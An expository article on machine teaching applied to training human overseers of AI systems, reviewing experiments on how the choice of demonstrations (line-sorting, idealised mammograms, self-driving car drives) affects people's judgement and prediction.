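# Choosing the demonstrations shown to human overseers, and how they affect human judgement

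## What overseers learn from examples, and how a teaching set is computed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what an AI system does, judging whether it is acceptable, and stepping in when it is not. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task. They stress that it does not arise by itself, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. Much of that training uses examples. A new overseer sees outputs, recordings or past cases, often with the correct verdict attached, and draws conclusions about new cases. Each example is called a demonstration, and all the demonstrations a person sees before starting work make up the teaching set.

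Overseers today do different jobs. Raters compare two or more answers from a language model and mark the best one, and developers use those choices to train the model further. Reviewers of agent transcripts read the log of an AI agent and look for steps it should not have taken. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as running code or filling in web forms. Operators supervise systems in settings where errors can do serious harm. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. They also include people less directly involved in individual cases, such as developers who watch for a gradual decline in performance and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties.

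Examples can teach an overseer to predict what the system will do, so that a safety driver knows before a junction whether the car will brake. They can also teach an overseer to judge a case, as when a rater studies thirty graded answers and then grades the thirty-first. Finally, they can teach an overseer when to rely on the system, such as which kinds of scan it usually reads correctly and which need a second look. A person can have one of these skills without the others, and may predict exactly what a system will do but misjudge whether it is a mistake, or judge single answers well without knowing which ones need checking. All three skills matter for what Gaube and colleagues call effective oversight, which ranges from taking over when a system reaches the limits of its competence, through catching faulty outputs, to dividing the work so that person and system together do better than either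 alone.

European law will soon require some of this training. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it (reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). The duty closest to training is in Article 26, which requires organisations that deploy such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. It also softened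 a more general duty on AI literacy, so that companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level.

None of these provisions specifies which examples, or how many, the training should contain. Langer and colleagues describe two ways an auditor might check compliance. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training. The other is a study of whether overseers detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. The study costs far more, but a badly chosen teaching set would pass the checklist.

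### Choosing examples on purpose

Machine teaching is the branch of computer science that treats the choice of examples as an optimisation problem. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, gave it a general form. For a given learner, find the teaching set D that minimises

loss(D) + effort(D).

The loss measures how far the learner is from the target after seeing D, where the target is the correct rule or the true description of whatever the learner should know. The effort measures the work of preparing, delivering and absorbing the examples; in the simplest version, every example adds the same fixed amount. The teacher, usually a computer program, already has the target and can predict what the learner would conclude from any set of examples, so it looks for the set with the lowest total of loss and effort. If any examples would add more effort than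 they take off the loss, the best set is empty.

Examples can help teach a skill that the teacher cannot fully put into words. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic but cannot copy that ability directly into a student's mind, so the geologist chooses informative rocks to show the student. Similarly, an experienced reviewer of AI outputs can recognise a failure on sight without being able to write down a complete rule for it.

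Ordinary machine learning works in the opposite direction. It starts with data, often a random sample, and an algorithm looks for the rule behind them. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, still introduce the field by contrasting randomly drawn examples with a helpful teacher who selects a set for a known target. Active learning lies somewhere between. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, define it as learning in which the learner chooses which cases the teacher will label. An active learner can avoid asking about cases whose answer it could work out for itself, but it does not know the target and has to search for it.

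### A threshold on a line

Cakmak and Thomaz credit the standard illustration to the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta. A position on a line from 0 to 1 can stand for how far a chatbot's reply departs from its instructions. Replies at 0.62 or above are failures, and the rest are acceptable. The learner knows that there is a single cut-off but not where it is. In this setting, a perfect learner never contradicts an example it has seen, so it places the cut-off between the highest acceptable reply and the lowest failure among those examples.

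Random replies narrow that gap slowly. If n replies fall at random on the line, neighbours lie roughly 1/n apart. The learner's error shrinks at the same rate, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many examples. Zhu and colleagues estimate that an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. Even with 1,000 random replies, there is about a 37% chance that none falls in the last thousandth of the line below the cut-off.

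An active learner searches for the cut-off by bisection. It asks about a reply at 0.5, which is acceptable, then one at 0.75 and one at 0.625, which are both failures. Each answer halves the interval that can contain the cut-off, so ten questions reduce it to 1/1,024 of the line. The teacher, who knows the cut-off, narrows the interval to 0.001 with two examples, an acceptable reply at 0.6195 and a failure at 0.6205. A closer pair would narrow it further without adding examples.

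| Error allowed | Random examples | Questions by an active learner | Examples from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10 | about 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | about 100 | about 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 10 | 2 |

A human rater might see no difference between replies at 0.6195 and 0.6205, and would then be puzzled to see them given opposite verdicts. Zhu's framework can account for this if the effort term includes it. He considers a learner with poor perception, for whom effort is c/ε, where c is a constant and ε is the distance between the two examples. With his measure of loss, the total becomes log(ε) + c/ε. As the examples move closer together, the first term falls and the second rises, and the sum is smallest when ε equals c. For c = 0.1, the best pair in the chatbot example is at 0.57 and 0.67. The learner can tell these two replies apart but remains unsure about the tenth of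 the line between them. The constant c depends on the learner's perception, so it has to be found separately before the best pair can be calculated.

Some targets need more than two examples. The teaching dimension, a measure that Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns introduced in 1995, is the size of the smallest set that leaves only one rule consistent with everything the learner has seen; for a whole class of rules, it is the number that the hardest rule in the class requires. Suppose that a reviewer describes each action of an agent by ten yes-or-no features, and that an action is a failure exactly when it deletes data and lacks approval. The reviewer knows only that some combination of features defines a failure. Each feature may have to be present, have to be absent, or not matter, which leaves 59,049 possible rules. Cakmak and Thomaz set out a procedure that needs four examples here:

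1. Show a failure.
2. Show another failure in which all eight irrelevant features have flipped, which proves that none of them matters.
3. Show an acceptable action that differs from a failure only in that it deletes nothing.
4. Show an acceptable action that differs from a failure only in that somebody approved it.

A reviewer who reasons without error can work out the rule from these four examples, but has to remember the earlier ones, compare them feature by feature, and notice what the second one rules out.

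Convenient procedures like this exist only for some classes of rules. Finding the smallest teaching set for an arbitrary rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Programs therefore often build the set greedily, at each step adding the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules. They may also have to choose examples from a pool of real cases, because artificial ones that suit the mathematics can look nonsensical to a human student, as Zhu and colleagues observe.

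### What the result depends on

How well a computed teaching set works depends on the accuracy of the learner model, the assumption about how the learner draws conclusions from examples. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher who may show only one point to teach a straight line through the origin with slope 1. A learner that simply fits the data takes its slope from the point, so (1, 1) teaches it the correct line. Many learning algorithms instead pull every estimate towards zero. Given a point (x, y), such a learner estimates the slope as xy/(x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the pull. With λ = 1, the point (1, 1) leads it to a slope of only 1/2. The teacher can correct for this by showing (1, 2), which is off the true line but leads this learner to a slope of exactly 1.

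If the teacher has misjudged the learner, however, the correction does harm. A learner with λ = 2 concludes from (1, 2) that the slope is 2/3. A learner that simply fits the data concludes that it is 2, so the optimised example is much worse for it than any correctly labelled point. Zhu and colleagues also note that false labels may raise ethical questions in education, and this concern applies with some force to overseers, whose job is to form an accurate picture of an AI system.

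Nobody has a formula for how people learn from examples. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) observe that most models of machine teaching assume a learner who makes no errors of deduction, which is untrue of people and of large language models that learn from a few examples. They aim instead for a teaching set from which an error-prone learner will, with high probability, learn an approximately correct rule. According to Zhu and colleagues, most teaching models also put no limit on the student's memory, although people forget and are sensitive to the order of examples. A person may also realise that a teacher picked the examples and infer something from the choice, whereas a standard algorithm treats them as a random sample.

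If overseers on a team learn in different ways but all receive the same teaching set, the teacher generally cannot teach every one of them perfectly and must choose whether to optimise for the average overseer or the worst. The teacher can find out more about how an overseer learns by testing them between examples and revising its learner model based on the answers, but this takes time and requires a model that already has roughly the right form.

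When people are learning how an agent behaves, the target is often its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A common model of the learner is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. A teacher who assumes an IRL learner looks for the few stretches of behaviour from which that learner would recover the goal. This works for a human viewer to the extent that the viewer reasons in a similar way.

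Only experiments can show how much a wrong learner model matters for people, and at least one set that was optimal for a machine worked worse for them than random examples. People who select demonstrations for overseers therefore need to know why machine-optimal sets can fail and how to choose better ones. They also need to know which effects come from limits of human perception, memory and attention and which would affect any learner, because the remedies differ. Wider spacing between examples or a reminder of earlier ones may help a person who cannot tell two cases apart or has forgotten one. Neither will help if the set leaves out a kind of failure and nothing in the remaining examples points to it.

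## Sorting lines by length: a machine-optimal set that was worse than random

In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), Patil, Zhu and colleagues found that a teaching set that was optimal for a machine was worse for people than random examples. They taught 600 people to sort horizontal lines into two categories, in effect "short" and "long", a task that resembles the search for a cut-off among chatbot replies. Lengths run from 0 to 1, and the decision boundary between the categories is at 0.5. Here, however, the categories overlap, so the same length can belong to either one, and the uncertainty is greatest near the boundary. Even a learner who knows the boundary and always picks the likelier category will be wrong on 21.6% of test lines on average.

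### A learner that compares new cases with remembered ones

Patil and colleagues used the Generalized Context Model (GCM), an exemplar model that the psychologist Robert Nosofsky introduced in the 1980s. It assumes that the learner stores each example with its label and compares new cases with the stored ones, rather than working out a rule such as a cut-off.

When a new line appears, the learner judges how similar it is to each stored line. An example at distance d has a similarity of e^(−cd), which is 1 for an identical line and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The learner adds up the similarities of all the long examples to get L, and of all the short examples to get S. It then answers "long" with probability

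(b + L)^γ / [(b + L)^γ + (b + S)^γ].

The parameter c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Patil and colleagues estimated it at 2.964, so an example a tenth of the scale away counts 74% as much as an identical one, and an example half the scale away 23% as much. The parameter b, called background similarity, represents irrelevant memories that the new line brings to mind. These add the same amount to both sides, which moves the answer closer to 50/50. The estimate for b was 5.066, so they add as much to each side as about five identical examples would.

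The exponent γ, the response-scaling parameter, determines how reliably the learner picks the category with the larger total. Patil and colleagues treat it as a measure of memory capacity because of a related model in which the learner retrieves one memory at a time. Each memory counts as a vote for its category, and the learner answers once one category is γ votes ahead. Averaged over many trials, this process gives the same answers as the formula. If 55% of the retrieved memories are for the right category, a learner who answers after one memory will be right 55% of the time. One who waits for a lead of five votes will be right 73% of the time, and one who waits for a lead of 48 will almost never be wrong. A low γ therefore describes someone who consults only a few memories before deciding.

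Patil and colleagues estimated the three parameters by fitting the model to people's average answers in an earlier experiment, reported in Giguère and Love's *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval* (2013). The fitted γ was 4.798. They then defined a high-capacity learner with the same b and c but a γ of 47.98, to represent a machine learning system that can draw on all its data at once.

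The fit alone does not prove that memory is what keeps γ low, because careless answers and wandering attention also make people's choices less consistent and would lower the estimate. In a published review, an anonymous NeurIPS reviewer also doubted the link, pointing out that the "high-capacity" learner is sensitive only to the examples next to the boundary, which does not sound like high capacity. Patil and colleagues replied that this learner does well on all the designed sets wherever their examples lie, and took this as support for their reading of γ.

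### Four sets of twenty lines

A computer program searched for the 20 lines that would give each learner the lowest expected error on 60 test lines with lengths spaced evenly from 0 to 1. To keep the search manageable, Patil and colleagues fixed the labels in advance, labelling every line above 0.5 "long" and every line below it "short". The designed sets therefore contained none of the noise in the test.

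For the low-capacity learner, the program chose a set that Patil and colleagues call Clump-Far, with ten short lines between 0.119 and 0.135 and ten long lines between 0.865 and 0.881. The high-capacity learner has no single best set, because its answers depend almost entirely on the short example and the long example nearest the boundary. If those two lie symmetrically around 0.5, it performs as well as any learner can. Clump-Far meets that condition, and so do many other sets, two of which Patil and colleagues picked for their experiment. Clump-Near has ten short lines at about 0.435 and ten long lines at about 0.565. Spread has lines at even intervals from the boundary outwards.

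The fourth set, Random, was the baseline. Patil and colleagues drew its line lengths from a uniform distribution and assigned labels with the same probabilities as in the test, so some fairly long lines were labelled "short". They simulated 10,000 such sets to find the average error.

| Teaching set | Where the 20 lines lie | Predicted error, low capacity | Predicted error, high capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
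| Clump-Far | two clumps far from the boundary | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Spread | even steps outwards from the boundary | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| Clump-Near | two clumps close to the boundary | 0.397 | 0.216 |
| Random | anywhere, with noisy labels | 0.332 | 0.262 |

A teacher who assumes a high-capacity learner has no reason to prefer any of the three designed sets, because each has 20 examples and leads such a learner to the lowest possible error. If the real learner has low capacity, however, the choice matters a great deal, and Clump-Near is expected to be worse than random selection.

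A test line at 0.75 helps to explain the difference. After Clump-Near, the ten long examples are 0.185 away from it and have a total similarity of 5.78, while the ten short examples are 0.315 away and total 3.93. Adding b to each total gives 10.85 and 9.00, so only about 55% of the memories that come to mind favour "long". With γ at 4.798, the learner gives the right answer with a probability of 0.71. After Clump-Far, the totals including b are 12.08 and 6.66, and the probability rises to 0.95. The high-capacity learner is almost certain to be right in both cases, because it keeps recalling memories until even a slight majority decides its answer.

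The same calculation for a line just above the boundary, and for the longest line in the test, gives a fuller picture of the low-capacity learner:

| Test line | Probability of the right answer after Clump-Near | Probability of the right answer after Clump-Far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

After Clump-Near, the learner misjudges even the longest line about a third of the time. That line is not very similar to either clump, and it is almost as close to the short clump as to the long one. Someone who had worked out a cut-off would never make this mistake.

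Clump-Far also has a drawback. Within about 0.1 of the boundary, the low-capacity learner would do better with Clump-Near. The drawback is small in this test because the borderline lines are so uncertain that nobody can classify them reliably. Overseers' work is often different, because a borderline output may have a definite right answer and may be exactly the kind of case the organisation wants a human to check. If the test gave more weight to such cases, the program might choose examples closer to the boundary.

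### What people learned from each set

Patil and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each one to one of the four sets. On each trial, a line appeared at a random place on the screen and the participant pressed one of two keys. Participants saw the word "Correct" or "Wrong" after each of the 20 training trials, but got no feedback in the 60 test trials. The main measure was test loss, which is the probability that an answer was wrong given the length of the line, summed over all of a participant's answers.

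People trained on Clump-Far or Spread had a significantly lower test loss than people in the other two groups. The Clump-Near group did worst. Its test loss was significantly higher than the Random group's (t = −2.394), even though the Clump-Near labels, all for lines close to the boundary, were free of noise. Participants in the Random group sometimes saw "Wrong" after giving the more likely answer, and in training they agreed with the ideal rule only 65.2% of the time, compared with 89.9% in the Clump-Far group.

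The difference between Clump-Near and Random is modest. With about 150 people in each group, this t value corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.28 standard deviations and a p-value of about 0.02. A strict correction for the six pairwise comparisons among the four groups would require a p-value below 0.008. However, the low-capacity model had predicted this result, so it is less likely to be a chance finding than an unexpected difference of the same size. Patil and colleagues report Clump-Near's disadvantage relative to Random only for test loss, and not for their other two measures, agreement with the ideal rule and consistency of answers. The advantage of Clump-Far and Spread over the other groups is better supported, since it appeared on all three measures.

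Nearly all participants could see the difference between the two clumps. After the test, Patil and colleagues showed everyone a line from each Clump-Near clump, side by side, and asked which was longer. The longer line was longer by 52 pixels, or about a fifth to a quarter, and 97% of participants chose correctly. This rules out poor eyesight or a bad screen as the main explanation. It points to memory, because in training each line disappeared before the next one appeared in another place, so people had to compare it with lines they remembered. What went wrong in memory is less clear. People may have retrieved too few examples, as they do in the model, or they may have remembered each length too imprecisely to keep the two clumps apart. In either case, seeing a short and a long line together during training could have helped.

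The order of the groups also favours the low-capacity model. If people were high-capacity learners, Random would have been the worst set and the other three would have tied, but the results were much closer to the low-capacity predictions. The evidence within the Random group is weaker. Each person in that group saw a different set, so Patil and colleagues could check whether people with less favourable sets did worse. Actual test loss correlated at 0.273 with the low-capacity predictions and at 0.203 with the high-capacity predictions. Both correlations are significant, but neither model explains more than about 8% of the variation between people.

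People learned well from Spread, a machine-optimal set that was exactly as good as Clump-Near for the high-capacity learner. They did at least as well with it as with Clump-Far, the set the program had computed specifically for a low-capacity learner (the difference in test loss was not significant, t = −0.8). A set's being optimal for a machine is therefore weak evidence about whether it will help or harm people. Clump-Near failed because all its examples were easy to confuse in memory. Spread also included lines close to the boundary, but it combined them with others that were clearly short or clearly long.

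### Idealised examples

Clump-Far and Spread are examples of idealisation, making a teaching set cleaner than reality by omitting or playing down ambiguous cases. Giguère and Love had already proposed idealisation in the study that supplied the parameters. They argue that people decide by retrieving a small, partly random selection of memories. For example, a radiologist looking at an X-ray may recall a few similar X-rays from earlier patients and judge the new one by how those cases turned out.

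This works badly when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that three quarters of the past cases resembling a new one were failures. The best policy is to call every such case a failure. Someone who recalls three of the past cases and goes with the majority will do so only 84% of the time, because sometimes two or three of the recalled cases will be acceptable ones. More experience does not help, since a larger store of memories contains the same mixture, and Giguère and Love conclude that such a learner can never reach the best possible performance. If every past case of this kind had been labelled "failure", any three memories would agree and the person would make the best choice every time.

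*Determinants of learning difficulty and boundary uncertainty in unidimensional category learning* (Giguère and Love, 2011) summarises two studies with simple visual categories and one in which people predicted the winners of real baseball games. Participants trained on either actual or idealised items, and all were tested on actual items. Those who trained on idealised items were more accurate in all three studies. In the two visual studies, the researchers idealised the training in two ways, varying how widely the examples were scattered and whether the feedback contained noise. Medical Xpress' *'Clean' your memory to pick a winner, study says* (2013) reports the researchers' suggestion that idealised training could make people's baseball predictions nearly as accurate as a statistical computer program's.

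Giguère and Love also predicted that machine learning systems which weigh all their training examples would gain nothing from idealisation. The figures from Patil and colleagues support this only in part. Their high-capacity learner had an expected error of 0.262 with Random and 0.216 with any of the designed sets, so clean and well-placed examples helped it too, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers had suspected. With only 20 examples, a few misleading labels can shift any learner's estimate of the boundary, so removing them helps every learner. With thousands of examples, the noise would average out for a machine but would still affect a person who recalls only a few of them. Part of the benefit of idealisation therefore comes from the small size of the teaching set rather than from human memory. The harm from Clump-Near is different, because the high-capacity learner did not suffer from it.

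The same reviewer objected that Patil and colleagues had built idealisation into their method and then presented it as a result. This is true of the labels, which the researchers fixed in advance, but not of the positions. The program could place lines anywhere between 0 and 1, and for the low-capacity learner it placed them in clumps far from the boundary but short of the ends of the scale. Moving the clumps in either direction increases the expected error.

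Training overseers on idealised cases, which all have clear verdicts, may help them classify new cases more accurately but give them a false idea of how often the system behaves ambiguously or how much experts disagree. They might then see no need to ask for a second opinion. A test of accuracy does not capture this drawback. An organisation that trains overseers this way could tell them that it has removed the unclear cases and roughly how common those are in practice.

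### From lines to mammograms and photographs

In the experiments with lines, the researchers knew exactly how ambiguous each item was because they had set the probabilities themselves. Nobody has this information about a log of an AI agent's actions or a medical image. In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) instead asked a separate group of people to classify mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) as normal or tumorous, and used their answers to estimate how ambiguous each image was. One group of learners then trained only on images that were relatively easy to classify, and another on a representative range. On a test with images of varying difficulty, the group trained on easy images was more accurate overall, but had trouble with images that looked very different from any in their training.

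That exception matters for oversight because a new kind of failure may resemble none of the clear cases. A team could easily apply the method by asking several experienced reviewers to judge the same outputs independently and using the cases they agree on as the core of the teaching set. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so outputs with a subtle error that they all miss could end up among the "clear" examples.

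Radiologists who train specialists have recommended nearly the opposite. Health Imaging's *Mammography interpretation difficulty affects more than number of errors* covers a study by Lars Grimm of Duke University Medical Center and colleagues, in which seven trainee radiologists and three experts read 100 mammograms. Grimm's team advises educators to include both cases that trainees find difficult and cases that experts rate as difficult. The study examined how readers cope with cases of different difficulty and did not compare groups trained on different sets, so it is weaker evidence about training than Hornsby and Love's experiment. But the advice is compatible with that experiment, because trainee radiologists already know what a typical tumour looks like, whereas beginners do not yet have a clear idea of the categories and are more easily confused by ambiguous cases.

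Other researchers have used machine teaching to train online workers to classify photographs. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla and colleagues (2014) modelled a worker as someone who holds one hypothesis at a time and may switch at random to another when feedback contradicts it. Their program chose images that would make workers likely to abandon wrong hypotheses, and it was effective in three image-labelling tasks on Mechanical Turk. In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns and colleagues (2015) used a program that adapted to each student, estimating what they knew from their right and wrong answers to choose the next image. This also made students better at classifying images.

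Both studies support the general idea that a teaching program should allow for human error, but they are weaker evidence about the particular failure of Clump-Near. Photographs differ in many features, and a program that selects them by their effect on a model of the student changes several of these features together, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from avoiding confusable images.

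A more direct test needs realistic images that vary smoothly between two categories, as the lines did. *Gist-first Learning Facilitates Category Abstraction Across GAN-generated Scene Space* describes how to make them with a generative adversarial network, a type of AI model that produces artificial images. The researchers used one to create indoor scenes that change gradually from one to the next, so they could place a decision boundary among the scenes and give one group of learners many more examples close to it than another. With this design, researchers can vary distance from the boundary in pictures almost as precisely as Patil and colleagues varied it in lines.

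### How much 20 lines can say about expert judgement

A critic might say that sorting lines for a few minutes has little in common with the work of an experienced overseer. Lines have only one feature, participants saw 20 of them, and the test followed immediately. One NeurIPS reviewer also noted that the experiment used a single distribution of test items, so the results might not hold for other distributions.

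The short training probably exaggerates the effect but does not fully explain it. Suppose the low-capacity learner sees 100 lines on each side of the boundary instead of ten, in the same two places. Irrelevant memories then matter much less. For the test line at 0.75, the probability of a right answer after Clump-Near rises from 0.71 to 0.84, and further repetition would not raise it above about 0.86. After Clump-Far, it rises from 0.95 to more than 0.99. Clump-Near therefore remains the worse set if γ stays the same. It might not, because people may learn to consult more memories as they gain experience, or stop relying on individual memories altogether.

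Longer training with realistic material is possible. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Evans, Kyle-Davidson and Raat (2023) gave 15 people without medical training nine sessions with mammograms, some with obvious abnormalities and some with no visible lesion. In a doctoral thesis on the same kind of learning, Raat found that training over several sessions worked, but that people had forgotten a significant part of what they had learned after seven to ten days. Patil and colleagues did not test anyone after a delay, so their results don't show which set people would remember best a week later. An organisation that trains overseers once and then puts them to work would need to know this.

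The limitation to one feature is more serious. Participants sorting lines only had to consider length, but a reviewer of an agent's actions first has to find out which of many features matter. A set of very clear failures may not reveal this. If every failure in the set both deletes data and runs at night, the reviewer cannot tell which of the two makes it a failure. Cases that differ in only one respect would show which feature matters, and these often lie close to the boundary. Patil and colleagues leave stimuli with several features and the order of examples to future work, though they suggest that starting with easy cases may be best.

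Experts also use rules they can state. Once a participant knows that every line longer than a certain mark counts as long, it hardly matters which examples come next. The same is true of an overseer who checks whether an agent had approval before deleting a file. The findings on lines are most relevant where people judge by resemblance to earlier cases because nobody has written an adequate rule, such as when a rater decides whether an answer is misleading or evasive. For beginners in such tasks, the evidence favours starting with a set that has many clear cases of both kinds over one made up only of borderline cases.

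## A self-driving car that shows how it drives: inexact inference and missing kinds of behaviour

A safety driver has to learn how a car behaves well enough to predict what it will do in traffic the driver has never seen it handle. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that chooses demonstrations for this purpose, and tests those demonstrations on people. The paper cites the line-sorting experiment by Patil and colleagues, in which people had to learn where one category ends and another begins, as evidence that teachers should allow for human limitations. The program allows for a different limitation, which is that someone watching a car cannot tell exactly which goal its path serves best.

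### A car with five costs

The simulated car drives on a three-lane highway with one other car. It starts in the middle lane at a fixed speed and has to either move into the right lane or drive straight on. Huang and colleagues produced 21,216 situations by varying this task and the other car's lane, distance and speed. In 14,144 of them, the other car makes no difference. The rest fall into three classes, and in each class the car can respond in two ways, which the researchers call strategies.

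| Class | Situations | Where the other car is | The two strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | in the right lane, which the car has to enter | speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | 1,768 | ahead in the middle lane | stay behind it, or change lanes to pass |
| Tailgating | 1,768 | behind in the middle lane | change lanes, or speed up |

The car takes the path with the highest reward, which is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. All five weights are negative, so each feature lowers the reward. A large penalty on closeness produces a defensive car that brakes and merges behind others, and a small one produces an aggressive car that cuts in. Huang and colleagues gave their car one fixed set of weights, written θ*, which made it not overly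 cautious about other cars. They wanted people to understand the car's trade-offs well enough to predict its behaviour, without having to name any numbers.

Most situations reveal little about the weights. On an empty road, a defensive car and an aggressive one both keep to their lane at a steady speed. They behave differently when another car is in the way. The program therefore chooses which situations to show, but that is all it chooses. The car's path always follows from its true weights, so every demonstration is truthful.

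To compare situations, the program needs a learner model. It treats the viewer as someone who begins with 1,000 candidate sets of weights, considers them all equally likely, and revises these beliefs after each demonstration by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ).

Here θ is a candidate set of weights, ξ₁ to ξₙ are the paths the viewer has seen, and P(ξ | θ) is how likely the viewer would consider a path if the car had those weights. The program greedily adds the situation that most increases the viewer's belief in θ*, until it has ten demonstrations or no other situation would increase that belief. For a viewer who rules candidates out, the greedy method comes close to the best possible set, because each demonstration rules out the same candidates whenever it appears, so delaying a good one has no benefit.

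### Exact and approximate viewers

The choice of demonstrations depends on the form of P(ξ | θ). In exact inference, this probability is 1 if the path is the best possible one under θ and 0 otherwise, so the viewer eliminates every candidate under which some other path would have earned a higher reward. The program needed only one demonstration to teach such a viewer the weights, because it found a situation in which every wrong candidate leads to a path at least slightly different from the true one.

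People cannot see or calculate that precisely. Huang and colleagues therefore defined approximate viewers, who compare the path they saw with the path that each candidate would have produced. If the distance between the two paths is d, a deterministic viewer keeps the candidate when d is at most a threshold τ and eliminates it otherwise. A probabilistic viewer never eliminates a candidate, but multiplies its probability by e^(−λd), where λ sets how strongly distance counts against it. They measured distance in three ways:

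| Measure | Two paths are close if |
|---|---|
| Reward | they earn nearly the same reward under the candidate weights |
| Physical path | the car is in nearly the same place at each moment |
| Strategy | the car uses the same strategy in both, such as merging behind |

The strategy distance is either zero or infinite, so it makes no difference whether the viewer is deterministic or probabilistic. This leaves five approximate models.

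An invented example shows why an approximate viewer needs more demonstrations. Suppose the car merges in front of another car. Under candidate A it would also have merged in front, on a path that is on average half a metre from the actual one. Under candidate B it would have merged behind, on a path six metres away. An exact viewer eliminates both candidates. A deterministic viewer with a threshold of one metre eliminates B but keeps A. A probabilistic viewer with λ = 0.5 multiplies the probability of A by 0.78 and that of B by 0.05. To teach either approximate viewer that A is wrong, the program has to find another situation, in which A leads to a visibly different path.

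Unlike Patil and colleagues, Huang and colleagues had no earlier experiment to estimate their learner models' parameters, τ and λ, from. They tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept the value that produced the most distinct demonstrations, provided that those after the first increased the viewer's belief in θ* by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. If a model does badly with people, the cause may therefore be the value of τ or λ rather than the way the model measures distance.

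Before recruiting anyone, they tested each teaching set on simulated viewers of every type. The exact viewer learned the true weights from all the sets, including a random one, so the choice among these sets would not matter if people reasoned exactly. Similarly, the three designed sets of lines were equally good for a high-capacity learner. The approximate viewers, however, learned very little from the random set. Sets computed with physical distance worked well for the widest range of simulated viewers.

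### What people learned from the chosen sets

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them among six teaching sets, one for exact inference and five for the approximate models. They excluded 30 people who could not say afterwards which two tasks the car might have, leaving 161.

After the demonstrations, each person faced six new situations, one for each strategy in the table of situations. In each, they saw four possible paths, two for each strategy, chose the one that best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They gained points equal to their confidence rating for a right answer and lost that many for a wrong one. With a constant confidence of 4, someone guessing at random would average −2, and someone who was right half the time would average 0. The score penalises confident wrong predictions most, which is sensible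 for a safety driver, but a difference between groups may come from accuracy, confidence or both.

People who saw the best set, the one for a deterministic viewer who compares physical paths, scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact-inference set (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues take this as support for their main hypothesis, that a teacher should allow for inexact inference. But they picked this model as the best of five after seeing the scores, which favours it in the comparison. A strict correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. Most of the other approximate sets did little better than the exact one, although they contained more demonstrations, so allowing for inexact inference did not reliably improve teaching.

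Physical distance did best of the three measures and reward did worst, though the differences among them were not significant (p = 0.07). People may judge a path by where they see the car go rather than by its reward, which they would have to work out. They also seem to notice differences within a strategy, such as how much room the car leaves when it merges behind another. Reward did worst even though the probabilistic reward model is mathematically the same as maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm that machines use to infer people's goals from imperfect behaviour. An algorithm that works well for machines learning from people may therefore be a poor model of how people learn from a machine.

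The number of demonstrations in a set barely correlated with how well people did (r = 0.03). Huang and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity. The evidence for this is limited because they did not vary the number of demonstrations separately from the kind. People shown a long set full of uneventful drives could do no better than people shown a short set, even if additional informative drives would have helped.

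### Eight random drives as a baseline

The main study compared ways of choosing demonstrations, but did not test whether choosing them was better than showing people whatever the car happened to encounter. Huang and colleagues therefore recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random situations. They used eight because no set in the main study was longer and because most random situations are uninformative. To avoid an unusually good or bad draw, they generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much an exact viewer would learn, and used the middle one. Everyone in this group saw the same sequence, unlike the random group in the line experiment.

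The best approximate set did better than the random one, but not significantly (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues add that exact-inference teaching seemed to do worse than random selection, but they report no test of that difference. Judging from the p-values and group sizes, the best approximate set was roughly 0.6 standard deviations better than the exact set and 0.3 better than the random one, if the tests were two-sided and scores varied about equally in all groups. The random set would then be about 0.3 standard deviations better than the exact set, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance with fewer than 30 people in each group.

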